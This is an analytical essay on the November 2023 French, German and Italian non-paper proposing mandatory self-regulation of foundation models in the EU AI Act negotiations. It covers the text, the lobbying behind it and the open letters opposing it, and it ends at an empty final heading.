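# The French, German and Italian non-paper on foundation models, November 2023

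## What the paper proposed and the negotiation it entered

Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* is a two-page non-paper, an informal position document used in EU negotiations that has no legal force. The three governments circulated it on Saturday 18 November 2023, as Agence Europe reported in *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. It dealt mainly with whether the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, should put binding duties on the developers of foundation models, which was still an open question. A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data at scale that others can adapt to many tasks; OpenAI's GPT-4 was the best-known example. The three governments wanted codes of conduct instead of binding duties, with one compulsory element and no sanctions at first. Negotiators hoped to finish the law on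 6 December.

### The AI Act and foundation models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft based duties on what people use an AI system for. The Commission wanted to ban a few practices and set detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment. The draft would also require that people be told when they are dealing with chatbots, deepfakes, or systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data. For all other systems, the Commission proposed only voluntary codes of conduct. The European Parliament's summary of the proposal puts the vast majority of AI systems in this group, including spam filters and video games. For most of the binding requirements, a breach could cost a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

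A foundation model fits badly into this design because it has no particular use until somebody builds a product on it. A product that serves many purposes, such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI built on GPT-4, is a general-purpose AI system. The Commission's draft had no provisions on foundation models or general-purpose AI systems. Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, trace how the Council, where the member states sit, tried to fill the gap. In 2021 the Slovenian presidency added an article that left general-purpose AI outside the law unless someone sold or used it for a purpose the law already covered. The French presidency that followed instead proposed duties for general-purpose AI that might be used as a high-risk system or as part of one. The Czech presidency then wanted such AI to meet all the high-risk requirements.

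Euractiv reported in *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) that the rise of ChatGPT, released at the end of November 2022, disrupted the negotiations. Parliament responded in June 2023 with a new Article 28b, which introduced the term "foundation model" into the text. The article would have imposed duties on every developer of a foundation model, whatever the risk category of the products built on it.

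Parliament and the Council must agree on a single text to pass an EU law, which they negotiate in closed meetings called trilogues, with the Commission also taking part. Spain held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2023, so it negotiated for the member states and could offer only what the other governments allowed. In the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a presidency note of 28 November, Spain asks the national ambassadors where they can be flexible, to get a revised mandate for 6 December. The note also sets out the two sides' starting positions. The Council's Article 4b covered general-purpose AI systems that might end up in high-risk uses, while Parliament's Article 28b covered the models themselves, before anyone put them into a product.

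### From 24 October to 18 November 2023

Spain went into the trilogue of 24 October with a tiered approach, with basic duties for all foundation models and stricter ones for the most powerful. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), an industry statement of the same day, describes the approach in detail. All developers would have to document the model and its training, evaluate the model on benchmarks and record the results of internal red-teaming, which Verfassungsblog (2023) explains as testing how well a model resists security bypasses and manipulation. Vetted outsiders would also red-team "very capable" models, which Spain meant to identify by the computing power used to train them. A further tier covered widely used general-purpose AI systems, with thresholds based on the number of business or retail users.

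The trilogue seemed to produce a deal on these lines. According to Kohn and van Neerven, Parliament gave up its plan for uniform rules on all foundation models and accepted that the heavier duties would fall on the leading developers, most of them outside Europe. But the law firm Morgan Lewis, in *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023), pointed out that the negotiators still had to define which models counted as "high impact". Without that definition, nobody could know which developers the upper tier would cover.

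Spain put forward a draft on 5 November. It would require every developer of a foundation model to supply technical documentation on the model's performance and limits and to show that it complied with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models would also have to register them in an EU database, assess their systemic risks and submit to audits. A plan for enforcement followed two days later. According to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), the Commission alone would investigate breaches of certain duties, on its own initiative or after a complaint, and could require a developer to open its model for inspection. Parliament and the Council still disagreed about how to set the threshold for the most powerful models. Parliament wanted it in the Act, while the Council wanted the Commission to set it by secondary legislation within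 18 months of the Act's entry into force. On 8 November Parliament's two lead negotiators, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, shared their own proposed criteria with other members.

The next day, delegations in the Council's telecom working party, a committee of national officials, openly opposed any regulation of foundation models. The committee meets behind closed doors, so the discussion is known from press reports and from people who relied on them. Euractiv described France as the driving force, with German and Italian support. Mangin, in *'AI Act', co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*, wrote of "several Member States, including France and Germany", which could include countries beyond the three that later signed the paper. Kohn and van Neerven attributed the change of course to pressure from national AI companies, chiefly Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral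 in France.

On Friday 10 November Parliament's representatives walked out of a technical meeting with the Council, reportedly two hours before its scheduled end, because there was nothing left to discuss. Kohn and van Neerven conflate this with the working party's meeting the day before. The Friday date is better supported, because Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, described leaving the room in an on-the-record interview for IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*. He said that if asked that day, he would have given the Act a chance of "maybe 0% or 10%". By the following Wednesday he again thought the odds of finishing it before the 2024 European elections were even.

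Agence Europe quoted Benifei as saying that same Wednesday that the talks might move forward if the rules on foundation models were taken out of the text and left to a future AI body and implementing acts, though he did not want that outcome. The paper circulated three days later. One parliamentary official called it "a declaration of war" in anonymous comments to Euractiv.

### The text, point by point

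About half of the two-page paper is preamble. In it, Italy, France and Germany say that they support comprehensive regulation of AI systems and welcomed the Commission's proposal from the beginning. That proposal, from 2021, had no rules for foundation models. The three countries also thank the Spanish presidency, ask for clear definitions and legal certainty, and want fewer "unnecessary administrative burdens" so that European companies can compete.

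The three governments' main premise is that the AI Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as ...", and that the inherent risks lie in the application. They present this as a description of the law, although whether the law should work that way was in dispute, and they give no argument or example to support it. Volker Wissing, the German digital minister, took the same position on the record in Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023), saying that Europe must regulate applications if it wants to be in the top AI league.

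The three governments use this premise to distinguish models from general-purpose AI systems. They write that regulating the systems "seems more in line with the risk-based approach". Binding rules could thus apply to ChatGPT but not to GPT-4. Agence Europe called the paper a U-turn, which is a fair description of the change from October's tiered approach. Over the longer negotiation, it looks more like a retreat to the Council's own earlier position, which addressed systems in Article 4b.

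For the models themselves, the governments oppose "un-tested norms" and propose to build "in the meantime" on "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The English is rough here (the verb is "instoring", apparently from the French *instaurer*, to introduce), so the choice between "shall", "must" and "could" elsewhere in the text may not be precise. The codes "could follow" two approaches: that of the Hiroshima process, through which the G7 countries had published a code of conduct for AI developers a few weeks earlier, and that of Article 69 of the draft Act.

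Article 69 of the Commission's draft gives little support to anything compulsory. It requires the Commission and the member states to encourage codes for the "voluntary application" of the high-risk requirements to AI systems that are not high-risk. The article covers systems rather than models, and no developer has to join a code. The codes under its successor, Article 95 of the adopted EU AI Act, are also voluntary.

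France, Germany and Italy then oppose a "two-tier approach for foundation models" in one sentence, again without giving a reason. In practice, rejecting that approach would put GPT-4 under the same regime as a start-up's much smaller model.

Defining a model card, a document in which a developer describes its model, and making it available for each foundation model "constitutes the mandatory element of this self-regulation". A card must address "some level of transparency and security" and include the information needed to understand the model's functioning, capabilities and limits. As examples from current industry practice, Italy, France and Germany list the number of parameters, the intended use and potential limitations, the results of studies on biases, and red-teaming for security assessment. They expect the codes to secure the flow of information along the value chain. A downstream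 company, which builds on or uses someone else's model, would need to know what that model could and could not do if binding rules applied to its own product.

This is close to the documentation that Spain wanted from every developer, which also included red-teaming results. The proposals differ more on enforcement. Spain proposed a Commission with investigative powers, while the three governments mention only an "AI governance body", which might help draw up guidelines and check that developers apply the model cards. Companies would have an easy way to report infringements to it, and "the authority" should make any suspected violation public. There would be no sanctions at first, and they could be introduced later only under certain conditions. The paper closes by suggesting that European technical standards could help the scheme adapt to future developments.

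### One complaint, followed through

Suppose a developer releases a foundation model with a card that gives the number of parameters, the intended use and the known limitations, but no red-teaming results. A company building a customer-service tool on the model notices the gap and wants to complain.

The developer has not clearly committed a breach. It has defined and published a model card, which is all the text expressly requires. Red-teaming appears only in the list of examples. Leaving out the results would break a rule if the eventual code of conduct required them, or perhaps if the governance body's guidelines did, but neither document existed. A card has to address some level of security, but a paragraph on access controls might be enough.

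If the code does require the results, the downstream company reports the gap to the governance body, and the authority should then publish the suspected violation. This puts some pressure on the developer early, because the text calls for publication on suspicion, without a prior finding or a hearing for the developer. A rival's mistaken complaint would presumably be published too. The text does not give the body any power to demand the missing results or order a new model card.

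If the developer now adds the results, the matter is over. If it refuses, it faces bad publicity and nothing else. For a penalty even to become possible, Italy, France and Germany require all of the following:

1. An observation period of "a defined duration" has run out.
2. The breaches concern the code's transparency requirements.
3. People have observed and reported such breaches repeatedly.
4. The developers have not corrected them.
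5. Someone has carried out a "proper analysis and impact assessment" of the failures and of the best way to address them.
6. Someone then decides to create sanctions, which the text treats as an option ("could then be set up").

One developer's repeated refusals might not meet the third condition, because the sentence refers to breaches and developers in the plural and does not make clear whether the problem has to be common in the industry. The list also ends with a system of sanctions, not a sanction against this developer. Fines in EU law would presumably need new legislation, and new penalties do not normally apply to earlier conduct, so the developer would in all likelihood never be fined for the card that started the complaint.

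The second condition matters more than it first seems. If the developer instead red-teamed its model, found that users could easily get working malware out of it, reported this in the card and released the model anyway, the card would be complete. The governments say that the codes would ensure "the security of the foundation models against abuse", so a code might well forbid such a release, and the downstream company could report it. But the release would breach a security requirement, and such breaches do not count towards sanctions however often they recur. A developer that skips red-teaming and says so in its card might avoid sanctions for the same reason, if the code treats the testing as a matter of security and only the reporting as a matter of transparency.

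### What the text leaves open

The governments do not say who would write the code. Draft Article 69 would allow individual providers, organisations that represent them, or both together to draw one up, and they could involve users and other interested parties. A developer could then write its own code, and the downstream company in the example would have to complain under rules written by the other side. The governments say that model cards will follow "best practices within the developers community", which suggests that the industry would write the code. The governance body's guidelines might reduce the industry's influence, but the paper says only that the body "could help" with them.

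The paper does not specify how long the observation period lasts, who sets its length, or what legal status the body has. Agence Europe took the body to be European, though the text does not specify this. The phrase "in the meantime" is also unclear. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), a German report on the leaked paper, took it to mean self-regulation for an interim period. If so, something should follow, perhaps technical standards or norms that have passed a test by then, but the governments name no event that would end the interim period.

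The term "mandatory" is the hardest to interpret. It could mean that the law obliges every developer of a foundation model to publish a card but leaves the contents to the industry. The paper supports this reading when it says that developers "would have to" define model cards and that they would make them available "for each foundation model". The AI Act would then need at least one provision on foundation models, whereas Agence Europe understood the three governments to want no rules for these models in the Act. Alternatively, the card could be compulsory only for developers that join a code, which fits "self-regulation" and Article 69 better. The wording slightly favours a duty for all developers, but the paper contains no legal provision that would create one, and it rules out sanctions during the initial period.

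The first press reports did not clear this up. In an early version of the Reuters story, *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*, Rinke (2023) wrote of "binding voluntary commitments" for both large and small AI providers. Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), which also drew on Reuters, described the commitments as voluntary but binding on providers that sign up, which is the club reading. Both reports add the argument that the rules should bind everyone, because customers would trust smaller European providers less if the rules bound only the big, mostly American ones.

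The leaked text does not mention the size of providers or the trust of their customers. Its sentence against two tiers does imply equal treatment of large and small developers, but the reasoning about trust must have come from somewhere else, possibly from officials who briefed the reporter or from another draft. According to the reports, Parliament also made a proposal in June that would at first have bound only major providers, but its June position covered all foundation models. A fuller version of the Reuters story quotes the paper directly and leaves out the passage about large and small providers.

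## The case for the paper and the interests behind it in each country

The arguments that Italy, France and Germany left out of their paper come from German ministers and officials, industry associations, and Aleph Alpha and Mistral, the young German and French developers with the most at stake. Some of the fullest versions came only in 2026, when two people from Mistral testified to a French parliamentary inquiry. Their testimony helps in judging the case, but it is weaker evidence of what persuaded the governments in 2023.

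### The argument against regulating models

The German government explained its view about three weeks before the paper, in a written reply to members of the Bundestag that the economy ministry sent on 25 October 2023 (*Antwort der Bundesregierung auf die Kleine Anfrage*). It argued that generative AI can serve many purposes and that its inherent risks, such as errors, hate speech, disinformation and discrimination, arise only when someone applies it. It concluded that regulation should start mainly with the application. On this view, rules on a model burden harmless uses along with dangerous ones, and the AI Act would cover the dangerous ones anyway.

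Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral on public affairs in 2023, compared AI to a hammer when he testified in May 2026. Nobody regulates hammers, he said, but the law forbids hitting people with them. According to the record of the hearing, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), he said that one powerful model might help the weather service study clouds, help a laboratory develop medicines, suggest cat videos, or run products for children, and he saw a problem only with the last use. The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, answered that a hammer does not decide where to strike. She was talking about the algorithms of online platforms, but her reply applies at least as well to foundation models, because their developers shape how they respond before any customer builds on them.

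The objection to "un-tested norms" is partly about timing. Franziska Brantner, a state secretary in the German economy ministry, told Reuters that the proposal could balance opportunities and risks "in a technological and legal terrain that has not yet been defined". If nobody yet knows which duties make a model safer, a law may impose the wrong ones for years, while developers can revise a code of conduct quickly. The argument had some merit while the negotiators could not agree which models should face the strictest duties.

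Critics of the tiered approach also objected that it amounted to a regulation within the regulation, because it would add a second set of classes, for models, to the Act's risk classes for uses. Spain intended to classify models by the computation used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). The German AI Association (2023), which represents more than 400 small companies and entrepreneurs, called this kind of classification impractical and inflexible. In DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement* (2023), more than thirty representatives of the digital industry went further and wrote that the concept of a "high-impact" model "cannot be measured and is not future proof". The three governments never mention computing power in their paper, so this part of the case came from industry.

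O objected that computing power measures the effort of training a model and has little to do with how people use it. He also expected powerful models to become easier to train, so that small companies would cross the threshold too. He would have accepted strict duties for risky fields or for companies with very many users. Spain's tier for widely used systems came close to the second of these, and the governments objected only to tiers for models.

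The argument about cost is that the same paperwork takes up a far larger share of a small company's staff. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told the inquiry that only fairly solid companies can bear the extra cost of regulation. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), he put Mistral's compliance team at five people out of about 1,000 employees. He called that manageable but thought it would scare someone just starting a company. Mistral had about 18 people in November 2023, according to *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors corporate lobbying, so a team of five would have been more than a quarter of its staff. This comparison overstates the burden of the AI Act, though, because Mensch was also talking about data protection and copyright law.

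This is a good argument against Parliament's original plan for duties on every developer. It is less persuasive against the tiers, which would have spared most young European developers the heavier duties. DIGITALEUROPE's signatories used Commission data to warn of costs well over €300,000 for a company with 50 employees, but that estimate is for placing one AI-enabled product on the market, so it adds little to the argument. The three governments wanted to keep the rules on applications, so their proposal would not have removed these costs. It could have raised them if developers gave downstream companies too little information to comply.

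### Germany

Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company that develops language models, had raised more than $500 million from a consortium of industrial companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Aleph Alpha CEO Warns Big Tech May Use Dominance to Control AI* (2024). In *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, Meyer (2023) names SAP and Bosch among Aleph Alpha's backers and describes the German government as an enthusiastic champion of the company. He infers that this explains Germany's position, but cites no official who said so and reports no lobbying by SAP or Bosch in particular.

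In its August entry in the Bundestag's Lobbyregister (2023), Aleph Alpha itself named the AI Act as a subject of its lobbying and listed the Chancellery, the ministries and members of the government among its contacts. For 2023 the company declared only €30,001 to €40,000 in lobbying spending and about a third of one full-time post, according to the Bundestag's Lobbyregister (2025).

Aleph Alpha had much better access to the German government than one would expect from these numbers. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), relying on the German watchdog LobbyControl, counted 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. The company met Chancellor Olaf Scholz, Economy Minister Robert Habeck and Digital Minister Volker Wissing, and its founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended the cabinet's retreat at Meseberg in August. LobbyControl obtained lobbying papers in which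 the company insisted that the law should cover applications and not models. The three governments took the same position in November. The papers are the most direct evidence of what the company asked for, but this report relies on the campaigners' description of them.

But ministers did not necessarily get the idea from Aleph Alpha. Microsoft had made the same case to the Commission in March 2023, according to minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained, and OpenAI had done so before it released ChatGPT. The Commission's 2021 draft also based its duties on how AI is used.

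The German government also had its own reasons. An official briefing published by FragDenStaat, a German freedom-of-information platform, attributes 73% of the large AI models since 2017 to the United States and 15% to China. To show how small the German share was, it compares the €28 million in venture capital that Aleph Alpha had raised by then with Microsoft's $10 billion investment. Officials who had these figures might have wanted light rules for Germany's most prominent developer even if it had never lobbied them. This is also an inference, but it requires fewer assumptions than the claim that a single company wrote German policy.

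The public record suggests that Germany hardened its position within about two weeks. In the October reply, the government accepted requirements for general-purpose AI, provided they were foreseeable, proportionate and achievable. It also warned that it might have to adapt its position at short notice. By 8 November it had a position on the models themselves. According to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung* (2023), Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the liberal FDP thanked the government for this position in the digital committee that day and took it to mean that the EU should not over-regulate. Anna Christmann, representing the economy ministry, confirmed that the position existed but did not describe it.

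The Council's working party held its contentious meeting on foundation models the next day. Germany therefore did not simply follow France at that meeting, although an anonymous source told Corporate Europe Observatory that Germany had increasingly supported the French position.

Different parties ran the two responsible ministries, and both defended the result. Wissing, then of the FDP, made the remark about the top AI league and also told Reuters that he was very pleased with the agreement. The economy ministry under Habeck, a Green, said that laws and state control should regulate the application of AI, not AI itself. Habeck had already called for "innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI" after French, German and Italian officials met industry representatives in October. Competitiveness is thus the best-supported German motive, since ministers stated it publicly.

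The governments' examples of what a model card could contain do not include training data, and a narrower interest may lie behind this omission. In the October reply, the government had welcomed transparency about training data in principle, as long as it was technically feasible and respected legitimate secrecy. The German AI Association, to which Aleph Alpha belonged, reported that its members who develop foundation models were particularly worried about copyright provisions. The omission suited these members, but there is no direct evidence that they asked for it.

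In late November Wissing suggested that standards bodies should set the rules. The non-paper already leaned toward this approach, and Christmann had told the Bundestag committee on 8 November that some of the points under discussion were suited to standards rather than the Act. Experts can update a technical standard without new legislation, which addresses the worry about locking bad rules into law.

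An anonymous participant in standard-setting told Corporate Europe Observatory that the work takes hours every week and that big companies keep whole teams for it. If that is right, the proposal would have favoured the large American developers, which could put more staff into writing the rules than a company with Aleph Alpha's resources could.

Aleph Alpha's CEO, Andrulis, called the finished Act "not horrible" and previous drafts "much worse", according to MLex's *EU’s AI Act is 'not horrible,' Aleph Alpha CEO says*. In a statement of 12 December, Aleph Alpha (2023) welcomed the political deal only "moderately" and warned that stricter rules than elsewhere remained a potential competitive disadvantage.

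### France

Most of the evidence on France's motives comes from outside the government. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that the French government found the proposed obligations too stringent, but named no minister or document. President Emmanuel Macron wanted technological sovereignty, meaning that Europe should not depend on American or Chinese companies for key technology, which gave him an obvious reason to protect a French developer. A French press article, *Qu'est-ce que Mistral AI*, quotes him as calling Mistral "un exemple du génie français", an example of French genius. The quote does not show his position on the obligations, so the link to the non-paper remains an inference. The closest the non-paper comes to stating this motive is the hope that European players can "carry our voice and values in the global race of AI".

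Mistral was less than seven months old when the governments circulated the paper. The company's founders had worked at Google and Meta, and they raised €105 million within about a month. Its representatives met Roberto Viola, who headed the Commission's digital department, just over two months after the company was created. Macron invited Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, to dinner at the Élysée. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote on Twitter afterwards that he had said something one week and seen the head of state make an announcement based on it the next. Corporate Europe Observatory believes that the dinner influenced French policy on the AI Act. Polu's post is good evidence of access, but the part the group quotes does not mention the Act.

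Mistral's closest connection to the government was O. He advised the president and the prime minister on the digital economy from 2017 to 2019, then served as secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022. In April 2023 he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral through his consulting company, and he advised it on public affairs until February 2024. The chair of the parliamentary inquiry set out this career at O's hearing, so the evidence of his financial interest does not come only from campaigners. Corporate Europe Observatory says France's public ethics authority had forbidden him to lobby his former colleagues in government or to own shares in technology companies, but it does not quote the ruling.

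Much of his lobbying was public. He was one of three people who initiated an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would regulate foundation models heavily and expose their developers to disproportionate costs and liability. He also wrote that the provisions on these models were "counterproductive" and would in effect prevent European language models from emerging. There is less evidence about what he did in private. Corporate Europe Observatory claims that President Macron listened to him and that he played an outsized role in the French position, but it identifies no meeting at which the two men discussed the Act.

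O's critics also accuse him of changing his mind when he changed jobs. As secretary of state in 2022, he told a conference in New York that "we need more regulation", even if that meant different rules in the EU and the US. He told the Assemblée nationale under oath that his positions had not changed at all. By his account, the original AI Act was balanced and the rules he opposed arrived only in September 2023. That date is wrong, because Parliament adopted its article on foundation models in June. His claim of consistency is more plausible, since he left office before ChatGPT appeared and his remark in New York was general. Still, he was in government for most of the French presidency of the Council in the first half of 2022, and that presidency proposed duties for some general-purpose AI. The duties depended on how the AI might be used, so they are compatible with his later view, but they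 show that the French government once accepted rules for general-purpose AI.

Mistral's partnership with Microsoft, announced in February 2024, raised the suspicion that Mistral had lobbied partly on an American company's behalf. Bertuzzi (2024), in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*, reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, spoke of "some months of work" on the investment, so the talks overlapped with Mistral's campaign for looser rules. The claim that Mistral acted for Microsoft is still an inference, and it doesn't fit well with Microsoft's own lobbying. In a position paper of 13 October, Microsoft wanted the Act to focus only on the most capable models, while the three governments rejected a separate tier for them. Google's position was closer to the governments', as it asked the negotiators to reject that tier.

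### Italy

There is little evidence of why Italy signed. Reuters quoted two German politicians on the agreement but no Italian ones. Corporate Europe Observatory and Meyer both name a German and a French developer, but none from Italy. Neither quotes Adolfo Urso, the minister for enterprise, or Alessio Butti, the undersecretary responsible for innovation.

Italian officials took part in the October meeting with industry, and Reuters reported that the German and Italian governments would discuss AI in Berlin on the Wednesday after the paper. Italy may have wanted closer cooperation with its two larger partners, or it may have shared their worries about competitiveness, but both explanations are guesses. In Germany, there are documents to support the explanation that a national champion had friends in government, but there is no comparable evidence for Italy. A country whose companies mostly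 use other companies' models would have had some reason to want stronger duties on developers, because its companies would depend on the information developers provide.

### Support from industry associations

The German and French industry federations, BDI and MEDEF, wrote to the negotiators to oppose two-tier regulation of foundation models and general-purpose AI. Table.Media reported the letter on 17 November, the day before the three governments circulated their paper. The working party had met more than a week before that report, so the letter probably reinforced a position the governments already held.

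On 23 November, DIGITALEUROPE and its co-signatories supported "recent moves by Member States" to limit the duties on foundation models to transparency, and asked negotiators not to regulate new European developers "out of existence before they get a chance to scale". They also pointed out that only 8% of European companies used AI, against a Commission target of 75%. They wanted companies along the value chain to divide responsibilities among themselves. That could work between firms of similar size, but a small company that builds on GPT-4 has little power to make OpenAI hand over information.

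In its statement of 30 November, the German AI Association agreed with the three governments that the Act should focus on high-risk applications, and it rejected a separate class of models with "systemic risk". But it supported a proposal in a Commission compromise text that developers should have obligations towards the companies that build on their models. It asked for "a clearly specified and defined list of minimum requirements" for a defined set of developers. This would be firmer than the non-paper's model cards, whose contents the industry would largely decide for itself.

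The association had a commercial reason for this, because many of its members use foundation models but do not develop them. It argued that without adequate documentation, these companies would face costly compliance work and liability risks they could not manage. Some would not adopt the technology, and European developers would lose customers. Others might turn to the largest developers, which can afford to promise business customers protection against legal claims. The association feared that too little documentation could strengthen the dominant companies that European developers hoped to challenge.

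## The case for binding rules in the counter-letters

In the two weeks after the three governments circulated their paper, researchers, authors and campaign groups called for the AI Act itself to bind developers and rejected self-regulation as a substitute. They asked for more than the German AI Association did.

### Who wrote to whom

Authors and translators objected within three days. Netzwerk Autorenrechte is a network of 15 associations with 16,500 members in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. In its *Offener Brief zur Haltung Deutschlands zur geplanten KI-Grundverordnung*, dated 21 November, it asked Scholz, Habeck and Wissing to abandon the German position. It cited Euractiv's report on the paper rather than the paper itself.

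On 26 November the philosopher Luciano Floridi and Michelangelo Baracchi Bonvicini, president of the AI4People Institute in Brussels, wrote to Macron, Scholz and the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni. Sixteen people, most of them professors, co-signed the letter, AI4People Institute's *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023). They asked for approval of the Act "in its original form". They presumably meant Parliament's version, though the original was literally the Commission's 2021 draft. The institute defends Parliament's version in its covering statement, AI4People Institute's *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023).

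The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reproduces long passages from two more open letters in *Give me compromise, or give me chaos*. He signed both, as did Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun of Meta, an opponent of binding rules. Other signatories included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the former Dutch MEP Marietje Schaake. One letter urged the German government not to rely on self-regulation. The other, from a few days earlier, addressed the public and called for obligations on large developers. This earlier letter is probably the one in Open Markets Institute's *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach*, since Marcus connects it with a campaign website for the tiered approach.

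Marcus wrote that the letter to the German government came out "today". It is very probably the letter that Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) says AI experts sent to the German government on 28 November, warning that a weakened or failed Act would be a "historic failure". The match rests on the addressee and the timing, because the passages Marcus reproduces do not include the "historic failure" sentence. The timing fits because The Innovator's *The EU AI Act’s Endgame*, a round-up of news from the last days of November, already quotes his post.

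A day before that letter, Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe (2023) and eleven other specialists made a similar case in the Le Monde op-ed *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l’intelligence artificielle*. Bengio signed three of these texts, and Raja Chatila, an emeritus professor at the Sorbonne, signed both the op-ed and the AI4People letter, so the texts are not fully independent of one another.

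### Who can find and fix a model's flaws

In the letter to the German government, the signatories argue that only the developer can deal fully with a model's inherent risks, because nobody else has access to its training data, the design of its guardrails or its likely vulnerabilities. They write that if the developer leaves a severe risk in place, nobody will remove it later. In the older letter, they say a foundation model could be a "single point of failure for thousands of downstream applications".

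The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, makes a more careful version of this argument in *Protect the EU AI Act*. It accepts that application developers can reduce factual mistakes, but argues that biased training data will lead to more discriminatory outputs whatever those developers do. It answers the objection that EU law regulates no other product at this level by arguing that OpenAI charges for access to its models and so treats the models themselves as products.

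Supporters of the paper argued instead that developers cannot know how others will use their models. Ralf Wintergerst, president of the German digital industry association Bitkom, said in its *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023) that a model's provider can neither foresee nor fully prevent the effects of applications that others build on it. Arthur Mensch of Mistral compared foundation models to the programming language C, in a comment that the software developer Willison (2023) reproduced on his blog two days before the paper. Mensch wrote that nobody regulates C even though someone might write malware in it, and that "we cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage".

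Wintergerst is right about risks that depend on context. Whether a recruitment tool treats applicants fairly depends partly on how an employer uses it, and OpenAI cannot check that. But Parliament and Spain wanted duties on models in addition to the rules on applications, so his point doesn't count against their proposals. Mensch's comparison has the same weakness as Cédric O's comparison with a hammer, since a developer shapes its model's answers during training.

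The argument for upstream duties is strongest for deliberate misuse. If somebody uses a model to write malware, there may be no downstream company for a regulator to inspect. The three governments could answer that the Act would still cover ChatGPT as a system. That answer works for OpenAI, but not for a developer that lets anyone download its model and run it privately, as Mistral had done with its first model.

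In their Le Monde op-ed, Bengio and his co-signatories write that even the designers of foundation models do not understand precisely how they work. This is a reason to test models before release, but also to doubt that developers can fix everything the tests find.

### Costs for the companies downstream

Suppose a small firm builds a recruitment tool on GPT-4. Recruitment is a high-risk use, so the firm would have to meet the Act's requirements and could face a fine if it failed. OpenAI holds some of the information the firm needs, such as what the model was trained on. Marcus and his co-signatories warned that without duties on OpenAI, European companies in this position would become "liability magnets". Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe feared that aircraft makers, car makers and the health sector might likewise end up solely responsible for unreliable models supplied by others.

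"Liability" is a loose term here, because the AI Act sets duties and fines, while other laws decide who compensates an injured person. Verfassungsblog also goes too far in writing that the governments' proposal "shifts all compliance and liability costs" downstream, since downstream companies would have had duties of their own even under Parliament's plan. Under the governments' proposal, they stood to lose the developer's help in meeting those duties.

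The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents about 45,000 small and medium-sized companies, could speak for the firms concerned. In *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*, the alliance asks for outside assessors to check very large models, so that smaller firms do not carry the compliance costs. It also welcomes deregulation for start-ups and medium-sized companies that develop models. Its president, Oliver Grün, wanted the law to regulate models only "if they dominate the market". The alliance thus agreed with the three governments about Mistral and Aleph Alpha, but not about OpenAI and Google.

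Supporters relied on model cards and, in the case of DIGITALEUROPE (2023), on agreements between companies. Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, warned that developers can often shape such agreements in their own favour. A good model card would help the firm with the recruitment tool find a flaw, but it would not oblige OpenAI to fix it. The firm would then have to work around the flaw, accept it or find another supplier.

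### Codes without penalties

The AI4People signatories considered codes of conduct insufficient "even when mandatory". They argued that a developer saves money by skimping on a robust code, so the scheme "rewards the companies that gamble" at the expense of those that comply. They also expected companies and sectors to write different rules, which would leave regulators supervising a patchwork.

The letter to the German government gives another reason, more specific to safety. A single unsafe model could endanger the public, so self-regulation would have to work for every developer, not just most of them. This is a good argument if such a model is possible, and the signatories' case for binding rules depends heavily on that premise.

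The Future of Life Institute cites X, formerly Twitter, as evidence that companies abandon codes. X left the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, and the Commission could not stop it. The example fits only if joining the non-paper's codes was optional, which the text leaves unclear. Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023), an opinion piece from a European think tank, calls "mandatory self-regulation" an oxymoron. That is a little unfair, since many countries require lawyers to join a professional body that writes its own rules. But those bodies can usually punish their members, whereas the non-paper ruled out sanctions at first.

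The best reply in the paper's defence is that publicity could hurt a developer before any fine did, and that a bad law is hard to correct. Wintergerst argued for thoroughness over speed and pointed to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which he said still caused legal uncertainty after five years. But according to Table.Media, the joint conference of the German authorities that enforce the GDPR opposed taking foundation models out of the Act, because the resulting legal uncertainty would unsettle citizens and companies.

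The two sides were closer than the letters suggest. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reports that by 27 November Parliament's negotiators were open to a code of conduct if it came with basic obligations. They wanted further binding rules only for models that posed systemic risks. At the same meeting, the Spanish presidency made clear that it did not intend to go beyond codes.

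### What model cards would add

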